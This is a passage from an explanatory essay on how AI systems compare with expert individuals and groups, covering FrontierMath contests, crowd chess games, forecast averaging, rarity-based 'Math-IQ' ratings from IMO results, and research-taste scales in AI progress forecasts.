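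One remedy is to limit how strongly the score affects the choice of answer. Faria and Smith keep this strength, β, fixed and use extra computing to sample more accurately from the resulting distribution. If the task has a definite answer, they then choose the most common one in the sample. On mathematics problems, their method kept improving at amounts of computing where best-of-N got worse. Halder and Pehlevan similarly find that choosing an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen, can beat always choosing the one with the top score.

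Judges also need testing on the kind of output they will rank. Si and colleagues' AI ranker picked the accepted paper 71 per cent of the time when given one accepted and one rejected conference submission. On the new research ideas in their experiment, it agreed with the reviewers' division into good and bad only 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Human reviewers agreed with one another only 56 per cent of the time, so even a panel of experts would have been poor at picking the best of the 200 distinct ideas.

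## One strong system against many people together

A system that beats the best person may still lose to a group, because different people solve different problems and catch one another's mistakes. One model can gain some of a group's advantage by trying repeatedly. On creative tasks, for example, ten answers from GPT-4 roughly matched those of ten people. For larger groups, the comparison depends on how one adds up the members' work.

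### Four ways to count

Collective output can mean any of these:

- **Best single result:** the best output of any one member.
- **Total:** everything the members produce, including repeats.
- **Pooled result:** the number of different problems that at least one member solves.
- **Joint product:** one output that the members make together, such as a bridge, an agreed forecast or a move in a chess game.

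Suppose three people and an AI system work separately on the same six problems.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | | 3 |
| Noor | Yes | | | Yes | | | 2 |
| Omar | | Yes | | | Yes | | 2 |
| The AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | | | 4 |

The AI's score of 4 beats the people's best individual score of 3, but it is lower than their pooled result of 5 and their total of 7. If the people have to choose one joint answer to each problem by majority vote, they get only A and B right, and their score falls to 2. They would do better if they could talk. Omar could show the others why his answer to E is correct, and two of them might find that they each have half of a solution to F.

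These measures of a group's output also grow at different rates as the group gets larger. If quality is normally distributed, going from a thousand people to a million raises the expected best result from 3.2 to 4.9 SD above the mean, but multiplies the total by a thousand. The pooled result rises until the only problems left are those nobody can solve. A joint product may get worse as the group grows if meetings take up too much of its members' time.

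No single number of people is equivalent to an AI system. A system that writes ordinary reports at a hundred times human speed produces as many as a hundred people do, but it might never write one as good as their best.

### Forty mathematicians and one model

In 2025 Epoch AI held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find out how well people do on FrontierMath, its collection of very hard, original mathematics problems. About forty people, all either experts in some field of mathematics or exceptional undergraduates, formed eight teams of four or five. The teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI. For comparison, OpenAI's o4-mini tried each problem once at its medium setting.

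| | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the teams' usual range | 3 | 13% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| High end of the teams' usual range | 6 | 26% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 8 | 35% |

The AI did slightly better than the average team and worse than the best teams. It solved no problem that all eight teams had failed to solve. With only 23 problems, a difference of one problem between the AI and a team is weak evidence that either is better.

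The pooled result gives people eight tries at each problem, while the AI had one, so Epoch AI considers it too generous. But the average team's score is probably too low, because the 16 advanced problems came from four fields and no team had experts in all four. Epoch AI put human performance between the two, at about 20 to 30 per cent.

It would be fairer to compare eight teams with an AI that gets eight tries. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that a later model, GPT-5, solved 29 per cent of the main set of problems with one try, 43 per cent with eight and 46 per cent with 32. If o4-mini's score had risen in the same proportion with eight tries, it would have been about 32 per cent, close to the teams' 35. Much of the teams' combined lead could therefore have come from having more tries.

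The time limit probably held people back more than it did the AI. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. With a week instead of an afternoon, the teams might have solved many more problems.

The contest also had a larger share of research-level problems than the full benchmark. Reweighting the results to match the benchmark gives 30 per cent for the average team and 52 per cent for all teams together. Epoch AI doubts this adjustment because it would also give o4-mini 37 per cent, although the model scored 19 per cent on the full benchmark.

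AI scores have since far exceeded even the highest of these human estimates. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3, the part of the benchmark that the contest drew on, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The old and new scores aren't strictly comparable, because an update that month addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If the answer key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure, so errors could have lowered the scores of both the teams and the older models.

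Tier 4 is a harder set that mathematicians added in 2025, and each of its problems condenses a weeks-long research project. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98 per cent on it for the company's newest model. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, henry (2026) gives Astra's score as 97.6 per cent and the best score at the tier's launch as about 5 per cent. Epoch AI called the tier saturated because AI systems had together solved every problem at least once. That result pools many models and attempts, just as the 35 per cent pooled people's results.

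Mathematicians already knew the answers to all of these problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, instead used 68 of the problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two, and the other four systems solved none. People's pooled result on this set is zero by construction, because the selection excluded every problem that anyone had solved. Astra's two solutions therefore show that it can sometimes do what all mathematicians together had not yet done, but not that it is better than all mathematicians together.

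### Crowds at the chessboard

A chess game against a crowd tests a joint product, since the crowd has to settle on one move at a time. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played one game on the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team played the move with the most votes, even without a majority. Four players aged 14 to 19 each recommended moves, and the crowd discussed them on a bulletin board. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

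In 1996 Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd that voted over the internet. The 1999 crowd did far better, largely because one of its advisers, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, collected everyone's analysis in one constantly updated tree of possible moves. Stronger players began sending her their ideas. On move 18 the other three advisers recommended the same move, but the crowd chose Krush's by 43 per cent to 35. It followed her on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

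Krush's tree helped voters choose between moves as well as find them. A crowd of 50,000 will usually include somebody who sees a good move, but most voters can't tell it from a bad one without help. However, the game is weak evidence about human crowds because many participants used chess programs.

In 2025 Magnus Carlsen drew a chess game against more than 143,000 people playing together as one side (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). The game took six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). The pieces on the back rank started in a random order, which made memorised openings useless. The crowd had 24 hours to vote after each of Carlsen's moves (Xataka On, *Magnus Carlsen Is the Greatest Chess Player in History*), and five coaches gave advice. Voting was optional, and the 508,000 votes over 32 moves average about 16,000 a move, or 11 per cent of the players.

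The crowd nearly lost a piece on move 5, when 35 per cent voted for a blunder and the winning move was only 700 votes ahead. Suppose each voter independently has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the good move and a 35 per cent chance of choosing the blunder, with the remaining votes scattered. A hundred voters would pick the blunder about one time in four, but 16,000 would almost never do so. If the two percentages were reversed, the larger crowd would almost certainly blunder. Adding voters makes the move that each voter is most likely to choose more likely to win, whether or not it is right. Coaches who can shift a few per cent of the votes may therefore matter more than thousands of extra players.

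At the end, most voters preferred a certain draw to playing on for a win. Carlsen thought the crowd had played soundly but with little enterprise. Voting tends to produce that style, because an original move is chosen only if thousands of people understand it. One drawn game is weak evidence of how the crowd would do over a hundred.

### Forecasts and the gain from disagreement

Forecasters can combine their work without discussion by averaging their probabilities. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

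The crowd's average has a built-in advantage:

Squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The variance of their forecasts is 0.027. The average forecast, 70 per cent, has a squared error of 0.09, which equals the average squared error minus the variance. The person who said 90 per cent still did better on this question, but it is hard to know in advance who will do best, and over many questions few individuals beat the average forecast.

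An AI system can beat nearly every individual forecaster and still lose to the average of their forecasts. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest with about 60 questions, ahead of most entrants but behind several individuals.

How AI compares with a crowd depends on who is in the crowd. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions and could not distinguish its accuracy from that of 925 people in a forecasting tournament. With so few questions, they could have missed a real difference in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the continuous test ForecastBench, reported in October 2025 that several models had overtaken the median forecast of the general public. The best of them, GPT-4.5, had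 a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the 0.081 of a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. The institute extrapolated that AI would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. All these results predate the models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to who would win now.

As with judges' ratings, averaging can't remove errors that everyone shares. If half of forecasters' average squared error comes from trusting the same misleading poll, averaging even a million forecasts won't remove that half.

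### Diversity against ability

If shared mistakes limit a group, choosing people who differ from one another might help more than choosing better ones. Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known case for this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their simulated solvers searched for the highest of many points around a circle, each with a random height. Each solver tried a short list of step lengths in order, moved whenever a step led higher, and stopped when none did. In a team, each member started where the previous one had stopped, and the team finished when no member could go higher.

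On average, teams picked at random reached higher points than teams of the best individual solvers. The best solvers had similar lists of steps and tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It assumes that no solver always reaches the top, and that wherever one solver gets stuck, some other type of solver can go higher. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Draw a very large pool of solvers at random. It will contain many copies of the single best type.
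2. A team of the best solvers from this pool therefore consists entirely of copies. It gets stuck wherever one of them would.
3. A large enough random team will almost certainly include every type of solver. Somebody can always improve on a point below the top, so this team always gets there.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The theorem compares a team of clones with a team that, by assumption, can't fail. A real team of top scientists isn't made up of clones, and a real random team may have nobody who can make progress when the others are stuck. So it gives no reason to expect that a random group would beat a group of experts.

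The simulation doesn't have this weakness, but it has another because its heights are random. If solvers can't use a point's height to predict the heights nearby, nobody can have much real expertise. Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that teams of the best solvers could win on smoother landscapes, where skill carries over from one problem to the next.

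The comparison with clones is fairly realistic for copies of one AI model, though. Suppose a system solves 70 per cent of a set of problems and its copies solve exactly the same ones. Three people who each solved 33 per cent, independently of one another, would together match any number of these copies, since 1 − 0.67³ is about 0.70. If each solved 20 per cent, they would together reach only 49 per cent. Diversity can make up for a large difference in ability, but only if the weaker solvers are good enough and fail on different problems.

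### Larger groups and their best members

In a society that learns by copying, the best person and the rest of the group affect each other. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) models this to explain why Tasmanians apparently lost skills such as making bone tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia.

In each generation of his model, N people try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Copying is hard, so most of them end up worse than their teacher, but a few get lucky or have a better idea. Their skills follow a Gumbel distribution whose peak lies a distance L below the teacher's skill and whose spread is s. The formula for the best of many product designs applies here too, so the best person's skill changes on average in each generation by

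−L + s(ln N + 0.577)

Skill grows if this is positive, which requires a population above exp(L/s − 0.577). If L is seven times s, the threshold is about 600 people. Below it, the best person in each generation is on average less skilled than the best in the previous one. A harder skill has a larger L, so it needs more people to sustain it.

Krist Vaesen objected in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that such models make strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners and whom they copy. The population needed to maintain a skill depends heavily on the assumed distribution. Replacing the Gumbel distribution in the example with a normal one of the same mean and SD, which has a thinner upper tail, raises the required population from about 600 to about two million. If pupils can never surpass their teacher, no population is large enough. Vaesen nonetheless concluded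 that Henrich's model largely survived his tests, while a later model based on it did not. Population size still matters with a normal distribution, but nobody can calculate how many people a skill needs without knowing the shape of the upper tail.

Henrich's model also affects what it means to beat the best human. An estimate based on eight billion independent draws accounts only for the greater chance of finding an exceptional person in a larger population. If people also learn from the best of the previous generation, the mean skill level can rise, and a larger population's lead over a smaller one grows with time. The best mathematician among eight billion people today would be far better than the best among the same number who had each started from nothing.

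### Turning quality into numbers of researchers

Forecasts of AI progress often need to measure better researchers and more researchers on the same scale. Tom Davidson, who models how AI could speed up its own development, measures the effect of a small improvement in researcher quality, finds how many extra researchers would have the same effect, and assumes that the pattern continues for larger improvements.

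He explains the method with illustrative numbers. Suppose that making researchers 1 SD better is worth as much as having three times as many of them in parallel. Tripling their number speeds up progress only 1.5 times, because they duplicate work and get in one another's way. If every further SD has the same effect, the multipliers build up:

| SDs above the average researcher | Equivalent number of average researchers | Pace of progress |
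|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 81 | 5.1 |
| 6.4 | 1,100 | 13 |
| 8 | 6,600 | 26 |

A researcher at 6.4 SD, the expected level of the best of eight billion people, is worth about 1,100 average ones. The factor of 13 applies if everyone in the workforce improves by that much. If a laboratory with 1,000 average researchers instead hired one such person, its effective workforce would roughly double, but its pace would rise by only about a third.

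The result depends mostly on the assumption that each SD multiplies the pace by the same factor. This amounts to assuming that research productivity is lognormal, and the evidence for that comes from scientists within the ordinary range. The next table varies the factor slightly. In its second row, the logarithm of the speed-up from each SD is a tenth smaller than from the one before, so the second SD multiplies the pace by 1.44 instead of 1.5. In the third row, it is a tenth larger each time.

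| Effect of each further SD | Pace at 6.4 SD | Equivalent number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 13 | 1,100 |
| A tenth smaller each time | 7 | 220 |
| A tenth larger each time | 30 | 10,000 |

A change from 1.5 to 1.44 would be very hard to detect by comparing average researchers with good ones, but at 6.4 SD it cuts the equivalent number of researchers by four-fifths.

Davidson suggests that the steps might grow near the top, because the most intelligent researcher in the world can find ideas that are easy for them but were nearly impossible for everyone before them, so nobody has taken those ideas yet. He guesses that the gain from the tenth-best person to the best is larger than comparisons lower down suggest. However, some of this advantage comes from arriving first, and a thousand AI systems of the same quality would be competing for the same ideas.

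Even the effect of a single tenfold increase in computing is uncertain. Davidson's main parameters imply that ten times as much effective computing for training (counting better algorithms as extra computing) makes researchers' progress four times as fast. He got 2.2 times from a calculation based partly on a survey of researchers at AI companies. After three tenfold increases, progress would be 64 times as fast by the first estimate and about 11 times as fast by the second.

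A more basic objection is that some work can't be divided. A thousand average physicists might never have found general relativity, so it seems meaningless to rate Einstein as equal to some number of them. Davidson accepts that perhaps no number of average people could match a genius, but replies that he uses the number of researchers only as a unit of account. His model assumes that quality can be converted into parallel researchers and that adding researchers keeps helping without limit. He considers both assumptions unrealistic and hopes they roughly cancel out. For the model to hold, the first SD must speed up progress by 1.5 times, and later ones must do the same.

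This reply works as long as the extra "researchers" represent better quality. The 1,100 then drops out of the calculation, leaving the factor of 13. The reply fails if a forecaster uses the same formula for actual copies. Suppose average researchers can never speed up progress more than fivefold, however many there are. A workforce at 6.4 SD might still be 13 times as fast, but one with 1,100 times as many average researchers would be five times as fast, and the formula would give 13 for both. Davidson's model is therefore more reliable when AI systems mainly get smarter than when companies mainly run more of them.

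## Rating an AI by how few people can match it

Converting SDs into numbers of researchers is useful only if we can estimate how many SDs above the human mean an AI system is. The rarity method is a simple way to do this from the share of people who can match the system at some task. It finds the point on a normal curve that only this share exceeds, then gives that point's distance from the mean in SDs or IQ points.

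### From a head count to a "Math-IQ"

Mathematics suits the method because its competitions have successive stages and published results. In the United States, pupils start with contests run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). The best qualify for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and six go on to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). IMO contestants, all under 20, have two sittings of four and a half hours each to solve six proof problems. Each problem is worth seven marks, so a perfect score is 42.

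One calculation from August 2026 divides the number of Americans who reach each rung in a year by the 4.1 million people in a year's birth cohort. About 7,000 qualify for the AIME:

1. 7,000 divided by 4.1 million is 0.0017, or about 1 in 590.
2. On a normal curve, this share lies above 2.93 SD.
3. With a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, the rating is 100 + 15 × 2.93, or 144.

For a perfect IMO score, the calculation assumes one American every two years, or 0.5 a year:

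1. 0.5 divided by 4.1 million is about 1 in 8.2 million.
2. On a normal curve, this share lies above 5.16 SD.
3. The rating is 100 + 15 × 5.16, or 177.

| Rung | Americans a year | Rarity | "Math-IQ" | First AI system credited with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME qualifier | 7,000 | 1 in 590 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| IMO team member | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) |
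| IMO gold medal | 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Google's Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
| Perfect IMO score | 0.5 | 1 in 8.2 million | 177 | Huawei's Celia and RedNote's dots-note-3.0 (2026) |

The top rung is 14,000 times as rare as the bottom one but only 33 points higher. Near the top, doubling the count of people who can match the AI lowers its rating by about two points, so moderate counting errors change the rating only slightly. Like an IQ scale, the method assumes a normal distribution without testing for it.

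### What the counts measure

The IMO lets every country send six people, so a country with 41,000 births a year has as many places as the United States. By the same method, its team members would rate 154 and the Americans 170, even if they were equally good. The limit has also changed. The United States had eight contestants in 1981, according to the IMO's results for that year, which would lower the American rating to 169.

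More importantly, the rule leaves out everyone who was good enough but didn't get a place. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for 2026 shows that the lowest-scoring American got 21 marks and ranked 205th of the 666 contestants. If 60 Americans a year could do as well, the rating for the rung would be 163.

Some people also fill more than one place. MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) notes that Alexander Wang was on the team for the fourth time. The 18 American places from 2024 to 2026 went to 14 people, with four new members in each of the last two years. Counting only new members raises the rating by about one point.

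The score needed for a gold medal changes from year to year. It was 32 marks in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, according to IMO's *Results*, and 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). According to IMO's *Contestant Persistency*, one American won silver in 2025 with 33 marks, which would have been enough for gold in 2026.

Perfect scores are so rare that their frequency is hard to estimate. No American got one in 2024 or 2025, and two did in 2026. If perfect scores occur at random, two in three years is consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 0.08 to 2.4 a year, which gives ratings from 182 down to 173. Perfect scores also cluster in years with easier problems. Four of the eight Americans got one in 1981, when 39 contestants from all countries scored at least 40, compared with eight in 2026.

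A larger problem is that most of the 4.1 million never trained for olympiads or entered a contest. They belong in a count of current skill because they can't match the AI today, but that count doesn't measure how rare the underlying talent is. If only one in ten of the people who could get a perfect score with training ever trains for it, the number with the talent is five a year and the rating falls from 177 to 171.

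Counting only people who entered changes the ratings more. About 300,000 students a year take the MAA's contests. With that number in place of 4.1 million, AIME qualifiers are 1 in 43 and rate 130, and a perfect score is 1 in 600,000 and rates 170. These figures are rough, because the MAA's entrants come from more than 30 countries and include middle-school pupils. A rating of 100 also now stands for the average entrant, who is probably better at mathematics than the average teenager.

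### The perfect scores of 2026

The top level depends on claims by two companies. Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) said in July 2026 that their systems had scored 42 on that year's problems. According to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, an AFP report in The Standard, companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said it had allowed no human intervention and had sent its solutions to the organisers for grading.

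Several outlets treated the scores as established. In the South China Morning Post article *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, for example, Chen (2026) called RedNote's result the first of its kind. By October 2026, however, the organisers did not appear to have publicly confirmed the scores.

A similar dispute had arisen the year before. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that IMO coordinators had graded and certified the company's score of 35. OpenAI, which also claimed 35, had used three former IMO medallists as graders. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about that year's contest, objected that consulting a few individual graders is very different from grading through the IMO's official channels. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* raises a related concern about openness,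 since human contestants' marks are published even when they score zero. A company can keep quiet about a poor result, so the announced scores may be higher on the whole than those of all the systems that tried.

The rating also depends on which system is being rated. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) points out that RedNote's claimed score came from a special branch of its model, run inside software that repeatedly generated proofs, checked them with tools and improved them. The company released a different model to the public. The human contestants had no tools. AlphaProof, on the second rung, took two to three days over its problems in 2024.

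Four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, reportedly also got full marks in July 2026. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that an investor, Deedy Das, ran the test himself and that AI agents did the grading, which makes these results weaker evidence.

### What full marks leave open

If all these scores are genuine, six systems have the same rating, and the exam can't show which is best or how far any of them is above 177. For this reason, a perfect score is usually called a lower bound. Strictly, it is a lower bound on how well the system did that day, and the system's ability could be lower because luck affects who gets full marks.

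Suppose a contestant has the same independent chance of solving each of the six problems.

| Chance of solving each problem | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% |

A system that fails one problem in ten gets full marks on an IMO paper more than half the time. A system that fails one in a hundred is only 1.8 times as likely to do so. Distinguishing the second system from one that fails one in a thousand would take dozens of papers, but there is only one IMO a year. Older papers are a poor substitute because their solutions are online and may have been in the training data.

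Human results vary as well. Alexander Wang scored 38 in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. The method would give him a Math-IQ of 171 in the first two years and 177 in the third. He may have improved, but the problems also changed. Nobody would normally call such a difference a rise in IQ.

The olympiad is also a narrow sample of mathematics. Its problems have known solutions that a teenager can find in a few hours. Research mathematicians choose their own problems and may spend years on one without knowing if it has a solution. The count leaves out nearly everyone who does mathematics for a living, since contestants must be under 20.

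### The choice of comparison group

Claims that AI systems are superhuman often rest on poor information about the humans. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines, which are the human results that researchers compare with those of AI models. They found that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI. They recommend that researchers plan these comparisons more carefully and report their methods, and they provide a checklist for doing so.

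Even with accurate baselines, whether an AI outperforms people can depend on which people it is compared with. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* (Thompson, 2021), a page updated until 2025, lists a GPQA score of 50.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, compared with 34 per cent for people with PhDs in other subjects and 65 per cent for people with PhDs in the subject of the question. On a reading test for schoolchildren, DeepMind's Gopher scored 71.6 per cent in 2021, just above the 69.4 per cent average of paid online workers and far below the human ceiling of 94.2 per cent.

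The olympiad results allow the same check on the rarity method. The next table rates AlphaProof's 28 marks in 2024 and a perfect score in 2026 against four groups. The figures for the first three groups come from counts of people, but the last row uses the mean and SD of the six American scores because six people are too few for a useful count.

| Comparison group | 28 marks in 2024 | 42 marks in 2026 |
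|---|---|---|
| Americans born in one year | 170 | 177 |
| Entrants to the MAA's contests | 162 | 170 |
| All IMO contestants | At most 120 | 135 |
| The American IMO team | 84 | 114 |

AlphaProof gets 170 in the first row because it counts as equal to an IMO team member. The IMO's results show that five of the six Americans scored higher than AlphaProof's 28 that year, so it was below average for the team. None of the four ratings is wrong, but readers need to know the comparison group to interpret them. A company that wants to replace a specialist should compare the AI with specialists, while someone who wants to know how many members of the public could do the same work needs to compare it with the whole population.

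### Uneven abilities and a single number

Calling the result an IQ suggests that it covers more than olympiad problems. There is some basis for this in people, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise these correlations with a single quantity, the g-factor. A person with an IQ of 177 in one kind of reasoning would probably be good at many others.

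Alfour's *There is no IQ for AI*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that nothing similar holds for AI systems. Their abilities did not arrive in the order people once expected, with simple skills before chess, essays and professional exams. A human scale could therefore be misleading at the time. Thompson's list records a verbal IQ of 155 for ChatGPT in March 2023, a score that about one person in 8,000 should reach, but Alfour observes that the best models of that year, though able to write rhyming poetry, failed to count the letter "i" in "inconspicuous".

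Readers of the essay replied that abilities are correlated across AI models. They cited a study that tested 1,232 models on one set of tests and 88 on another, and found that a single factor explained 85 per cent of the differences in performance. One objection is that many of these models were adapted from the same few originals, so the number of independent models was much smaller. A commenter on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* added that people may have a g-factor largely because their brains have much the same structure.

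Even a strong common factor among AI models wouldn't justify converting a Math-IQ to an IQ. It would mean that a model better than other models at mathematics is probably better at other things too. The conversion also requires that a model with the mathematical skill of a one-in-eight-million person have that person's other abilities. The correlation across models can't establish this, since all of them could be excellent at mathematics and poor at judging a photograph.

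Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more general objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there is no neutral way to decide how much each of the many possible goals and environments should count. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines outstanding abilities with failures that few people would share, sometimes within one field.

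To see why the weights matter, suppose an AI system is 5 SD above the human mean at olympiad problems, 1 SD above it at essays and 3 SD below it at making sense of cluttered scenes. Suppose also that a capable person is 1 SD above the mean at all three.

| Weighting | AI system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| All three equal | 1 | 1 |
| Olympiad problems count double | 2 | 1 |
| Cluttered scenes count double | 0 | 1 |

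The system can tie, win or lose even though its abilities are the same in every row. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a system can do well on an IQ test without having broad abilities, and can make a bizarre mistake despite having them. People, for example, fall for optical illusions but are still considered intelligent.

This objection is much weaker against a rating for a single task. One can say that about one American in eight million gets full marks at the olympiad, and that an AI system has done so too, without taking a view on general intelligence. One commenter on Alfour's essay defends this approach and suggests tracking AI progress with separate tests for skills such as coding, persuasion and small research projects. The rarity method is easiest to defend when it is limited to counting how many people can match an AI at a named task, without converting the result to an IQ.

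### When nobody can match the system

The method works only if at least one person can match the AI. With eight billion people alive, the highest possible rating is about 195, for a system that exactly one person can match. If nobody can match it, the count is zero and the normal curve gives no finite rating, so the method has the same ceiling as percentiles.

Some ratings are already at this limit. Thompson gives the leading models of 2025 an IQ equivalent of at least 195, which corresponds to about one person in ten billion, more than the world's population. He also lists reasons for caution, including that IQ scales become unreliable above about 155. A rating of 200 would mean one person in 76 billion, which is more than nine times the world's population. Because no population that large exists, such a figure describes the assumed curve rather than real people.

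Chess gets round the problem by comparing players with one another. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The best programs are 863 points above the strongest human, who should therefore score about 0.7 per cent against them. Programs don't need human opponents to reach such ratings, because they can play slightly weaker programs, which have played weaker ones still. The scale has no top, and it makes no assumption about how ability is distributed among people.

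Mathematicians don't play against each other, but they can be rated against problems instead. Each problem gets a difficulty rating equal to that of a solver with a 50 per cent chance of solving it. If the best people solve half of one set of problems and system A solves 91 per cent of it, A is 400 points above them. If A solves half of a harder set and system B solves 91 per cent of that, B is 400 points above A and 800 above the best people. Those people should then succeed about 1 per cent of the time on problems that B solves half the time.

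If a system solves every problem, its rating has no upper limit until somebody finds harder ones. The links in the chain also assume that people and AI systems find the same problems hard. If a problem is easy for people and hard for machines, it has no single difficulty, and the unevenness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe returns within one subject. A lead of 800 points gives only the odds of success, so it doesn't show how much extra useful mathematics the system could produce.

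Open problems provide harder questions, with no known limit on their difficulty. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions to problems posed by Erdős would count in a rating based on open problems, although they could never affect an olympiad score. But the number solved is hard to interpret, because many experts have spent decades failing to solve some problems, while others are open mainly because few people have tried them.

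Another proposal is to have AI systems write the tests. A system would pass if it could pose questions that experts can't answer, even with their usual tools, but whose answers anyone could check. This is too easy, because a computer can multiply two enormous prime numbers and ask for the original pair, which no known method could recover in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The computer that wrote the question started from the answer, so a stricter version requires the system, or a different AI, to solve the test without the answer key.

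## Estimates of the best researcher in AI forecasts

Some forecasts of AI progress use the rarity method in reverse. They assume AI will reach a certain number of SDs above human researchers and calculate how much better its research would be.

The most detailed example is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts when AI could do all the research at a company trying to build AGI, and how soon superintelligence might follow. The model separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and learning from their results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company then runs short of computing power to run them. After that, it gains more from choosing better experiments.

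### One scale for people and AI

The model gives the median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SD higher, a taste of 3.7. This means that the second researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Taste is assumed to be lognormal, so someone s SDs above the median has a taste of

3.7^(s / 3.1)

Each standard deviation (SD) multiplies taste by about 1.5. Tom Davidson also uses a constant factor per SD when he converts quality into a number of parallel researchers, but AI Futures Project considers the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than taste.

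AI systems are placed on the same scale. Their position depends on effective training compute, which counts better software as extra compute. Each doubling of effective compute moves AI up by a fixed number of standard deviations, about 0.4 with the model's median settings, which improves AI's taste by about 19 per cent.

AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is then the mean of all its researchers' taste, human and AI. The next table uses the AI's taste in place of each replaced researcher's.

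| AI's position | Researchers replaced | AI's taste | Company's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | – | 1.09 |
| 1 SD below the median | 16% | 0.7 | 1.11 |
| Median | 50% | 1.0 | 1.23 |
| 1 SD above | 84% | 1.5 | 1.59 |
| 2 SD above | 98% | 2.3 | 2.34 |
| 3.1 SD above | 99.9% | 3.7 | 3.70 |

AI makes little difference at first, because it replaces only the weakest researchers. Improving the AI's taste from 1 SD below the median to the median raises the company's taste by about 10 per cent. Improving it from 1 SD above the median to 2 SD above raises the company's taste by 47 per cent, because by then nearly all the research relies on the AI's taste.

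### The milestones and their populations

AI Futures Project defines two milestones for AI researchers. A *superhuman AI researcher* has as much taste as the company's best human researcher and can do all the coding. A *superintelligent AI researcher* exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice their lead over the median professional.

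These gaps are in standard deviations (SD). If the best researcher is 3.1 SD above the median, a superintelligent AI researcher is another 6.2 SD higher, at 9.3 SD. Each 3.1 SD multiplies taste by 3.7, so the AI's taste is 3.7³, or about 50, times the median. A normal curve that fits the same two human values would put it at about 9 times the median, and a Pareto tail would put it at about 15,000 times.

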